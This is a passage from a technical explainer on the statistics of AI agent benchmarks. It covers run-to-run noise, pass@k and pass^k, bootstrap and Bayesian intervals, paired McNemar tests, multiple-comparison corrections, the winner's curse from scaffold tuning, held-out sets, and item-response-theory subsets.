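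The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. The standard deviation of a single score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. A reported gain of two or three points from one run of each agent could therefore be luck. The models were Qwen3-32B, a version of it with extra training for coding, and Mistral's Devstral 2. None of these is among today's leading models, and more capable agents may well score more consistently.

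Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the noise in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and in four the noise grew. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B's scores at temperature 0 ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. A model at temperature 0 always chooses the most likely next token, which should make every run identical. But servers process requests in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently each time, which can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely.

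Once two runs differ by one token, the model continues each run from different text. The first difference typically came within the first 1% of a run. For the coding version of Qwen in one scaffold, the median first difference was at the fifth token at the model's usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same task, for example, matched for 93 tokens. One run then searched a single file and put new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The other searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

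Lowering the temperature can also change what the benchmark measures. In one scaffold, the score of Qwen's coding version fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature went from 1.0 to 0. Miller advises against using temperature to reduce noise, partly because it can turn within-task variance, which reruns average out, into between-task variance, which they cannot reduce. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions with chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the between-task variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

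Run-to-run noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tasks, so going from 500 tasks to 50 multiplies it by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. If the smaller set had the same mix of difficulty, the median standard deviation would rise from 1.5 points to 4.7, and the gap between the best and worst of ten runs would be roughly 7 to 19 points. The invented agent's run-to-run noise is lower than that median, at $\sqrt{0.063/50}$, or 3.5 points. The agent resembles Devstral 2 in the better of its two scaffolds, where an average score of 63.5% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.74.

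Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median noise level, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent. This assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. On 50 tasks, the same calculation gives nearly 90 runs. Even then, the result would apply only to those 50 tasks, because the calculation leaves out variance between tasks.

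### Best case and worst case over several attempts

Repeated runs also answer questions that a single pass rate cannot. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced with τ-bench, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the agent passed task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, the estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

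The binomial coefficients count the ways to choose $k$ runs from the $m$ available. If an agent passed a task in seven of ten runs, 3 of the 45 possible pairs of runs contain only failures and 21 contain only passes. The task therefore contributes $42/45 = 93\%$ to pass@2 and $21/45 = 47\%$ to pass^2.

In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the coding version of Qwen passed 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt in one scaffold. Over five attempts, it passed 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). Devstral 2 had a narrower range in its better scaffold, with a pass^5 of 49.1%, an average of 63.5% and a pass@5 of 76.2%. The largest gain in these tests from allowing five attempts instead of one was 24.9 points. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on 106 long office tasks with partial credit, where taking the best of three attempts raised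 scores by about eight points.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several proposed fixes and keep one that works. A customer whose refund goes wrong isn't helped by the fact that the agent would have got it right in four other attempts, so a company handling refunds should look at the ordinary pass rate and pass^k. Comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 is never fair.

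Pass^2 also gives a quick estimate of the intraclass correlation. Two independent attempts at task $i$ both succeed with probability $p_i^2$, so pass^2 estimates the average of $p_i^2$, and subtracting the square of the pass rate leaves the between-task variance. The invented agent has a pass rate of 70% and a pass^2 of 63.7%, so its estimated between-task variance is $0.637 - 0.7^2 = 0.147$. If all its tasks were equally hard, its pass^2 would be 49%.

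### Computing an interval from repeated runs

The simplest sound method is to average each task's runs and compute the standard error from the 50 averages. Miller recommends this method, which automatically includes both parts of the variance.

The *cluster bootstrap* does the same by resampling whole tasks, keeping all five runs of each task together. For the invented agent, this gives a standard error of about 5.6 points, while resampling the 250 runs individually would give the misleading 2.9.

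A *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the runs within each task, which Anglin describes as more conservative. It would give the invented agent about 5.8 points, because the task averages already contain run-to-run noise and redrawing the runs adds some of that noise again. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends this method for agents that operate ordinary software. Within each app, the method redraws the scenarios, then the environment settings that the test varies, and finally the runs.

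Both methods extend to tasks that come in related groups. If 50 tasks use ten databases, five tasks to each, an agent that misreads one database may fail all five tasks that use it. The bootstrap should then draw whole databases, keeping each one's tasks together. With a correlation of 0.2 between tasks that share a database, the effective number of tasks is $50/(1+4\times0.2)$, or about 28, and the standard error for one run per task rises from 6.5 to 8.7 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error.

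A *hierarchical Bayesian model* describes the structure directly. A simple version for one agent is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = \beta + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\tau^2),$$

where $\beta$ sets the agent's general level, $u_i$ makes task $i$ easier or harder than usual, and $\tau$ measures how much tasks differ. The analyst sets a prior for each of $\beta$ and $\tau$. Because all tasks help to estimate $\tau$, the model does not take a few runs at face value. If the agent passes a task five times out of five, the model estimates a high chance of success, but less than 100%. More terms can represent databases, scaffolds or other agents.

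*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared such models with simple intervals, an ordinary bootstrap and the cluster bootstrap. The simple intervals and ordinary bootstrap, which ignore the hierarchical structure, gave biased estimates that could make AI models look different when they were not. On an agent benchmark, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted considerably with the amount of data, while the Bayesian model's estimate of how much reasoning helped was four times less sensitive to it. This stability does not show that the estimate is accurate, because a prior holds estimates steady whether or not it is right. NIST also found that a related kind of model gave narrower intervals than plain averages but required more assumptions about the data.

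One such assumption often fails. Many models give each agent a single ability and each task a single difficulty, and treat repeated runs as independent coin flips with the resulting chance of success. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, also presented at ICML in 2026, found much more variation than this allows on a mathematics competition and on Toolathlon, an agent benchmark. They let the chance itself vary around its predicted value $p$, following a beta distribution with concentration $\kappa$. The variance of the number of passes in $m$ runs is then

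$$m\,p(1-p)\left[1+\frac{m-1}{\kappa+1}\right].$$

With $\kappa = 4$ and five runs, the variance is 1.8 times what it would be if the runs were independent coin flips. Agents kept almost the same ranking, but the usual methods substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known security flaws, also found that the more flexible model fitted its repeated runs far better. The extra variation may arise because an agent is unusually good or bad at a particular task for its overall level. For a single agent, intervals based on task averages already include this variation, which is a good reason to prefer them when a full model isn't needed.

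### Conditions that all the runs share

Reruns also do not average out conditions that stay the same in every run, such as the computers that run the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by six points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the limits on memory and time raised scores on the same benchmark by about 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out under the limits but that agents solved reliably without them. On an 89-task benchmark, five tasks are worth 5.6 points.

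Running the benchmark ten times on a slow machine will give ten similar scores, all lower than a faster machine would give. More tasks would not solve this either. Terminal-Bench's builders therefore changed the test conditions in version 4.0, following Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing limits that do not affect the result.

Evaluators must also decide how to score runs that crash. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) excluded the roughly 27% of Terminal-Bench runs that ended in infrastructure errors, such as failed logins and crashed environments. Mustahsan and colleagues instead counted failed runs as wrong answers. Counting a crash as a failure lowers the score for something the agent may not have caused. Excluding crashes can raise the score if the hardest tasks crash most often. A report should state which rule it used and how many runs were affected.

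The scaffold is another shared condition. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral 2 averaged 63.5% in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a gap far larger than run-to-run noise. This gap does not matter to a company that will deploy the model and scaffold it tested. For claims about the model alone, Hardy and colleagues found that even infinitely many similar tasks would barely make rankings more reliable, because most benchmarks had tried only two or three scaffolds.

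### How many runs to buy

Repetition can still be good value when tasks are expensive. Let $c_t$ be the cost of building and checking a task, and $c_r$ the cost of one run. A budget $C$ then buys $n = C/(c_t + m c_r)$ tasks with $m$ runs each. Putting this into the variance formula gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{C}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)(c_t + m c_r).$$

When we multiply out the brackets, only two terms depend on $m$: $m\,\sigma_b^2 c_r$, which grows with more runs, and $\sigma_w^2 c_t/m$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of runs is

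$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}}.$$

Suppose a task costs $1,000 and a run costs $10. For the invented agent, the best number of runs per task is $m^* = \sqrt{100 \times 0.063/0.147}$, or about 6.5. A budget of $50,500 would buy 50 tasks with one run each, for a standard error of 6.5 points, or 47 tasks with seven runs each, for 5.8 points, so giving up three tasks is worthwhile here. The exact number of runs matters little, since five runs on each of 48 tasks also give 5.8 points. If a run cost $100, as it might for a day-long task, the best number would drop to two.

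This calculation assumes that the builders test only one agent. They pay for each task once, but they pay for new runs every time they test another agent. With $A$ agents, the cost of a run in the formula becomes $A c_r$, and the best number of runs falls by a factor of $\sqrt{A}$. At $10 a run, it is about 1.5 for 20 agents. For 100 agents it is below one, so each agent should attempt each task once and the remaining money should go into more tasks. A benchmark that many people will use for years justifies far more spending on tasks than a test for one product.

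A team using someone else's benchmark pays nothing for the tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues advise that, to estimate an agent's general pass rate, the team should run every available task once before repeating any. With a budget of 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance, four runs on each of 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten. Once the team has used all the tasks, only more runs can improve precision further. Repeated runs improve precision more when comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the between-task variance then cancels out of the difference between their scores.

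## Comparing two agents and ranking many

Suppose a second agent attempts the same 50 tasks as the invented agent and passes 30. It scores 60%, ten points behind. Wilson's 95% intervals for the two agents overlap, running from 56.2% to 80.9% for the first and from 46.2% to 72.4% for the second. Checking for overlap is a common but poor way to judge such a gap, because two agents can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap.

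### What the overlap check gets wrong

Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even for agents tested on different tasks. If both scores have a standard error of $s$, the intervals stop overlapping once the gap between the scores reaches $2 \times 1.96s = 3.92s$. But the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = 1.41s$, so a gap of $1.96 \times 1.41s = 2.77s$ is significant at the usual 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate lowers the false-alarm rate to about 0.6%, but it misses many real differences.

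The check also ignores the fact that both agents attempted the same tasks. A set with many hard tasks pulls both scores down and barely affects the gap. Miller therefore recommends subtracting the scores task by task and computing the standard error from the differences. This requires the result for each task:

| | Second agent passes | Second agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent passes** | 25 | 10 |
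| **First agent fails** | 5 | 10 |

The difference is 1 on the ten tasks that only the first agent passed, −1 on the five that only the second passed, and 0 on the rest. If the agents disagree on a share $q$ of tasks and the gap between their pass rates is $\delta$, the variance of the measured gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_A - \hat p_B) = \frac{q-\delta^2}{n},$$

a form that Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use for pass-or-fail results. Here $q = 15/50 = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.10$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.29/50}$, or 7.6 points. If the agents had attempted separate sets of 50 tasks, the variances 0.21 and 0.24 would add up and the standard error would be 9.5 points. Pairing gives the same precision as about 78 tasks for each agent without it, and costs nothing. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points.

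### An exact test

When both agents pass a task, or both fail it, the result tells us nothing about which one is better. The *exact McNemar test* therefore looks only at the tasks on which they disagree. *PEAR* (2026), a paper on debates between language models, uses it to compare two methods on the same questions. If neither agent is better, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin flip. The chance of ten or more heads in 15 flips is

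$$\frac{\binom{15}{10}+\binom{15}{11}+\cdots+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}} = \frac{3003+1365+455+105+15+1}{32{,}768} = 0.151.$$

Since the second agent could equally have come out ahead, we double this to get $p = 0.30$. Two equally good agents that disagree on 15 tasks would split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. The first agent would have needed to win 12 of the 15 for the result to be significant ($p = 0.035$).

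Fewer disagreements can be stronger evidence of a difference between the agents. Suppose the second agent had passed 29 tasks, all of which the first agent also passed. The disagreements would then split six to zero, with $p = 2/2^6 = 0.03$, but the agents' separate confidence intervals would still overlap by more than 14 points.

Pairing only works if both agents attempt the same task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a review of a planned experiment, which found that one setup altered the code repository before the agent saw it and the other did not. This made the pairing invalid, even though the tasks had the same names. Published scores alone are also not enough for a paired comparison, because two percentages do not show how often the agents disagreed.

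### How large a gap a small set can detect

The number of tasks should be checked before the test, since a set that is too small will probably miss the difference that matters. If the agents are equally good, the measured gap has a standard error of $\sqrt{q/n}$, and it is significant when it exceeds 1.96 times that amount. If the true gap is $\delta$, the measured gap will be above $\delta - 0.84\sqrt{(q-\delta^2)/n}$ in 80% of tests. To detect the gap with 80% power, that value must reach the threshold for significance. Solving for $n$ gives

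$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With 30% disagreement and a true gap of ten points,

$$n = \frac{(1.96\times0.548 + 0.84\times0.539)^2}{0.10^2} = \frac{1.527^2}{0.01} \approx 233.$$

Going the other way, with $n = 50$ the smallest detectable gap is about 21 points. (Miller's power formula uses $q-\delta^2$ in both places and gives 228 tasks and 20 points. The exact McNemar test is a little more cautious than either approximation, so it needs somewhat more tasks.) The required number also depends on how often the agents disagree:

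| True gap | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 40% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 626 tasks | 940 tasks | 1,254 tasks |
| 10 points | 155 tasks | 233 tasks | 312 tasks |
| 20 points | 37 tasks | 57 tasks | 77 tasks |

If one agent really is ten points better than another, a test on 50 tasks has at best a one-in-four chance of detecting the difference. When one agent passes and the other fails on 30% of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 89 tasks, can detect a gap of about 16 points or more, and SWE-bench Verified, with 500, can detect a gap of about 7 points or more.

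*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found that three agents produced acceptable reports 9.5%, 9.5% and 21.4% of the time, but paired tests on 70 prompts showed no statistically significant difference between any two of them. The paper warns that the tests do not support its headline ranking.

Repeated runs help more when comparing two agents than when estimating a single score. If both invented agents have an intraclass correlation of 0.7, run-to-run noise accounts for 0.135 of the 0.29 variance in their per-task difference. Running each agent five times cuts the noise contribution to 0.027 and the standard error of the gap from 7.6 to 6.0 points. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one run to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. McNemar's test no longer applies with several runs per task, so the analyst should instead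 subtract the two agents' averages on each task and compute the standard error from the 50 differences.

### Comparing every pair on a leaderboard

A leaderboard with 26 agents contains $26 \times 25/2 = 325$ pairs. If all the agents were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 16 false differences.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) corrected for the number of comparisons when ranking 11 agents on 110 programming tasks in the game engine Unreal. It used an exact McNemar test on all 55 pairs of agents and applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 55, the next by 54, and so on. This keeps the chance of finding any false difference at 5% or below. After the correction, 27 pairs still differed significantly. The top two agents, running Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, scored 46.4% and 34.5%. Of the 29 tasks that only one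 of them solved, the first agent solved 21, which gives a p-value of 0.024 before correction and 0.482 after.

La and colleagues label the other 28 pairs "ties", which is misleading because failing to establish a difference between two agents does not show that they perform equally well. The measured gap between the top two, for example, is almost 12 points, with an uncorrected 95% interval from about 2.5 to 21.

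In August 2026, an analyst posted a similar study of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard on a web forum. It covered 52,104 runs from 26 entries, each with at least five runs on most or all of the 89 tasks. The analyst weighted every task equally and compared all 325 pairs of entries with a bootstrap that resampled whole tasks. The analyst then corrected for the number of comparisons with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values and compares the $i$-th smallest with $0.05 \times i/325$. This method aims to keep false differences to about 5% of those declared. It is less strict than Holm's correction and finds more real differences.

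Of the 25 pairs of neighbours on the leaderboard, 24 could not be separated. The agents ranked 5 to 13 all scored between 62% and 67%. Even if the 26 agents' scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, neighbours would be only four points apart. With five runs on each of 89 tasks, two agents like the invented pair would need a gap of nearly nine points for a significant difference. Across all 325 pairs, however, about 77% could be separated, so the leaderboard does distinguish strong agents from weak ones. Terminal-Bench's builders later said that the crowding of scores into a narrow range was one reason they made the harder version 3.0.

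The post calls the remaining 23% of pairs "statistically equivalent", but a failed test does not show that. As Jarmak puts it, "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal." To show equivalence, an analyst has to choose a margin, such as five points, and show that the interval for the gap lies entirely inside it. This takes far more data. For two equally good agents that disagree on 30% of tasks, an 80% chance of success requires about

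$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2 \times 0.30}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}030$$

tasks. No agent benchmark of 89 tasks can come close to that with one run per task.

The ranking also applies to an older version of the tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1%.

### How much of a rank belongs to the scaffold

The analyst also found that some models' scores changed a lot from one scaffold to another. Claude Haiku 4.5's two entries were 22 points apart, and Claude Opus 4.5's four entries spanned 15 points. The spread was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (8 points across two scaffolds), Qwen3-Coder-480B (6 across three) and Gemini 3 Pro (4 across four).

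The post concludes that users should worry more about choosing a scaffold than about choosing between the top models. Worrying about the scaffold is reasonable, but the post's comparison is uneven because it compares the gap between the best and worst of several scaffolds with the gap between neighbouring ranks, which is small by construction. As the analyst acknowledges, the leaderboard data also didn't include different models run in the same scaffold, so they cannot show how much of a score comes from the model.

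A controlled comparison gives firmer evidence that scaffolds matter. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) kept the model and the Terminal-Bench tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold. The model scored 24% with a simple, deliberately untuned scaffold and about 46% after the most successful of five models used to tune it had improved that scaffold.

The scaffold can change which model ranks higher. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's Codex CLI, just above Claude 5 Fable's 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code. In Terminus 2, the benchmark's own scaffold, Claude 5 Fable led 80.4% to 78.2%. Both gaps are too small to establish which model is better. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page reports results for each combination of model and scaffold because the scaffold can affect the score.

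### Reporting the best of many attempts

Scaffolds are easy to change, so developers usually try several versions before publishing a score. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of the invented agent on the 50 tasks, and every version has exactly the same chance of passing each task. Their expected score is 70%, with a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.5 points. The highest of $K$ such scores is on average

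$$E\big[\max_k \hat p_k\big] = 0.70 + \kappa_K\,\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten versions $\kappa_{10}$ is 1.54, so the developer can expect to report about 75% without having improved anything. Fifty versions would add about eight points. Statisticians call this effect the *winner's curse*.

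This calculation includes only run-to-run noise because all ten versions attempt the same tasks, and the same tasks are hard for all of them. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains that errors shared by all candidates cancel out of the score differences that decide the winner. If the versions were good at different tasks, luck in the choice of tasks would add to the inflation.

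A McNemar test assumes that the two agents were chosen before anyone saw the results. A developer who picks the best of ten versions and then compares it with a rival is still exposed to the winner's curse. The developer should count all ten versions as comparisons, or test the winner again.

Fresh runs remove the part of a lead that came from run-to-run noise. In Jarmak's tests of coding agents, one setup led another by 0.054 on a set of five tasks, and a single task accounted for the whole lead. After three new runs of each setup, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead had shrunk to 0.0035.

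Testing on new tasks is a stronger check because it also exposes improvements that fit only the old ones. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) retested two leads that versions of a small coding agent had shown on 30 tasks. On 40 new tasks, the scores were 20 against 19 and 22 against 21, so neither lead reappeared. The developers had revised both leading versions in between, so the replication was imperfect. Six versions that attempted all 70 tasks solved between 37 and 44, with no detectable difference between them. According to the paper, one version's score is the most likely to be inflated because it was the last in a series whose developers looked at results on these same tasks as they worked.

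### Tuning on the same small set

Trying ten versions at once is a mild form of selection. More often, a developer changes the agent, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats this for weeks. Each decision can favour changes that happen to suit the benchmark's particular tasks, even if the model never saw them in training.

Hu and Tang measured how much selecting on a small set of questions inflates the score. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for classifying text and solving school mathematics problems. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the program kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. The researchers also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. After 11 to 20 rounds, the score on the selection set had become inflated by 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 points with 64 and 1.7 points with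 256. These were not agent tasks, but the sets were similar in size to agent benchmarks. The invented agent's 50 tasks fall between 16 and 64, while Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 and GameEngineBench's 110 fall between 64 and 256.

For agents, the evidence is more mixed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a method in which a model reads the records of earlier runs and rewrites the scaffold. When they tuned and tested on all 89 Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks, the average pass rate of three models rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. They then tuned on 45 tasks, chose the best scaffold on another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34, where the average was 63.2% both before and after tuning. They conclude that the method overfits, adapting to the tuning tasks without improving the agent generally. That is plausible, but 34 tasks are too few to rule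 out a real gain of a few points, and the gain on all 89 tasks was only 2.1 points.

Other tuned scaffolds have improved on tasks outside the tuning set. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports a gain of 9.0 points on GAIA2, an agent benchmark set in simulated environments, and a gain of 5.9 points after tuning in a different environment. In HarnessOpt-Bench, the rise from 24% to about 46% was measured on Terminal-Bench tasks that the tuning model had never seen, and is far larger than noise could explain.

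*TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tuned a scaffold on 300 recorded runs from outside the benchmarks it was tested on. The scaffold scored 95.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 5.6 points above the strongest baseline, which is a difference of five tasks out of 89. If each agent had run once, the p-value would be 0.06 even if the scaffold had solved every task the baseline solved plus five more. This result alone is therefore weaker evidence than the size of the gain suggests.

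### Keeping some tasks back

These studies could distinguish real gains from overfitting because they kept some tasks out of tuning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, found that many agent benchmarks had inadequate held-out sets or none. They argue that the right held-out set depends on how general the agent is meant to be. An agent for one airline's customer service needs to be tested on new requests to that airline. Supporting a claim about customer service in general requires testing the agent on companies that the developers did not use for tuning.

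Ursekar and colleagues divide the tasks into three sets. The tuning model can study individual runs on the development set, but sees only total scores on the validation set, which it uses to choose between versions. It has no access to the test set, which the evaluators use only after the model submits a final version. In most cases the final test score was lower than the best validation score. Choosing versions by their validation scores would produce this pattern, but so would a test set that happened to be harder, and Ursekar and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

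The final choice must not depend on the held-out score either, because a developer who checks that score after every change is using the held-out tasks for tuning. *MemoHarness* (2026) reached 0.833 on its held-out Terminal-Bench tasks during tuning, but reports 0.806, the score of the version that did best on the validation tasks.

Holding back tasks makes a small benchmark much less precise. If the builders of the 50-task set hold back half, the standard error of a 70% score on the remaining 25 is 9.2 points, and the smallest detectable gap between two agents rises from 21 to about 29 points. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a reported gain, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

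*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get more from a limited number of tasks. Once tuning has ended, the method takes the surviving versions and a pool of tasks not used in tuning. It splits the pool many times, using one part to decide how much weight each version gets and the other to score the result, and averages the scores over the splits. Each task can therefore be used for both selection and testing, though never for both in the same split. The average estimates how well the selection procedure works on new tasks, which predicts future performance better than the winning version's score does.

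## Using task difficulty to learn more from few tasks

The calculations so far give every task equal weight, but some results are much more informative than others. The invented agent's developers learn almost nothing when it passes a task that every earlier agent passed, but they learn something about how good it is when it passes one that half of the earlier agents failed. The best argument for small benchmarks is that a few well-chosen tasks might replace a much larger set once builders know from other agents' results how hard each task is.

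### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models behind exams such as the SAT, places test-takers and questions on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance that an agent with ability $\theta$ passes task $i$ is

$$p_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the task's *difficulty*, the ability at which an agent passes half the time. The *discrimination* $a_i$ sets how steeply the chance of a pass rises with ability. An agent one unit above a task's difficulty passes it 73% of the time if $a_i = 1$ and 88% of the time if $a_i = 2$. The Rasch model is the simpler case in which every task has a discrimination of 1. Analysts estimate the task parameters from earlier agents' results, a step called calibration, then hold them fixed to estimate a new agent's ability.

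The *Fisher information* measures how much one result narrows down the ability. It is the squared slope of the curve divided by the variance of the result, and since the slope is $a_i p_i(1-p_i)$,

$$I_i(\theta) = \frac{[a_i p_i(1-p_i)]^2}{p_i(1-p_i)} = a_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i I_i(\theta)}}.$$

A task with a discrimination of 1 gives the most information, 0.25, when the agent has an even chance of passing it. The information falls to 0.0475 if the agent passes 95% of the time and to 0.0099 at 99%. About 25 tasks that an agent passes, or fails, 99% of the time therefore give as much information as one that it passes half the time. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so a task with a discrimination of 2 gives as much as four tasks with a discrimination of 1 and the same chance of being passed.

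### An example with five tasks

Suppose the builders have calibrated five of the 50 tasks, all with a discrimination of 1. The invented agent passes the three easiest and fails the other two. In the Rasch model, the best estimate of its ability is 0.75, the value at which the expected number of passes equals the actual number, three.

| Task | Difficulty | Result | Chance of passing at ability 0.75 | Information | Share of total |
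|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | Pass | 99.1% | 0.009 | 1% |
| B | −1 | Pass | 85.2% | 0.126 | 20% |
| C | 0 | Pass | 67.9% | 0.218 | 34% |
| D | 1 | Fail | 43.8% | 0.246 | 39% |
| E | 4 | Fail | 3.7% | 0.036 | 6% |

The information from the five tasks adds up to 0.635, which gives a standard error of 1.26. Tasks A and E add very little information, since the standard error at the same ability would only rise to 1.30 without them. Five tasks with difficulties of about 0.75 would give total information of 1.25, about as much as ten tasks with the original spread.

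With only five tasks, the 95% interval for the agent's ability still runs from −1.7 to 3.2, which means its chance of passing task C could be anywhere from 15% to 96%. Buran and Čadek found that agents' results vary more than the Rasch model allows, so the real uncertainty is even larger.

The model can also turn an ability into a score. It predicts the agent's chance of passing each task it has not attempted and adds these predictions to the observed passes. If the predictions for the other 45 tasks add up to 32, the estimated score is $(3+32)/50 = 70\%$. This estimates the score on those 50 tasks only. Even if the estimate were exactly right, the Wilson interval for the agent's pass rate on new tasks would still be 56% to 81%.

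### How small the subsets can be

*tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) popularized this approach for language models. Using earlier results, it fits a version of the statistical model that gives each language model several abilities. It then groups questions with similar parameters and runs one question from each group, weighting the result by the group's size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, 100 selected questions predicted new models' scores to within about two points on average. For a model that scores 70%, the average error with 100 random questions would be about 3.7 points.

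Agent benchmarks leave less room to cut tasks, since many have fewer than 100. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) tested keeping only the tasks that earlier agents had passed in 30% to 70% of attempts, using eight agent benchmarks. The table shows the rank correlation between the resulting rankings and those from the full sets, where 1 means the order is identical. The random subsets were about the same size as the selected ones.

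| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Rank correlation, selected tasks | Rank correlation, random tasks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ-bench, airline | 28 of 50 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task version | 21 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 15 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| SciCode | 4 of 65 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

The rule failed on SciCode, a scientific coding benchmark, because only four tasks fell within the range. On Terminal-Bench, it did no better than random selection. But random subsets are less predictable, and on τ-bench's airline tasks the worst random subset had a correlation of only 0.71. Choosing the hardest tasks worked worst, because most agents failed them and the results couldn't distinguish one agent from another.

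These correlations overstate how well the subsets work, because the selected tasks also count towards the full score, which builds in some agreement, and because very strong and very weak agents are easy to put in the right order. When Ndzomga selected tasks with some scaffolds and tested on another, even the best selection method for each benchmark put about one pair of agents in ten in the wrong order. Score predictions worsened more than rankings did. The share of variation in full scores that the subsets could predict fell from 90% to 65%, so Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set. Using fewer tasks can also save little money, as when dropping 22 airline tasks saved a median of $9.80 per agent.

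A team that tests one product repeatedly usually needs the score itself. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions written by people and takes about three hours to run. The study calibrated difficulty on 287 earlier runs and tested several methods on the next 287. Its preferred method sorts the questions by difficulty, cuts the list into equal groups and takes the middle question of each, so the subset covers the whole range of difficulty. The errors below are average distances from the full score, in points.

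| Questions run | Error, random | Error, spread by difficulty | Rank correlation, random | Rank correlation, spread by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

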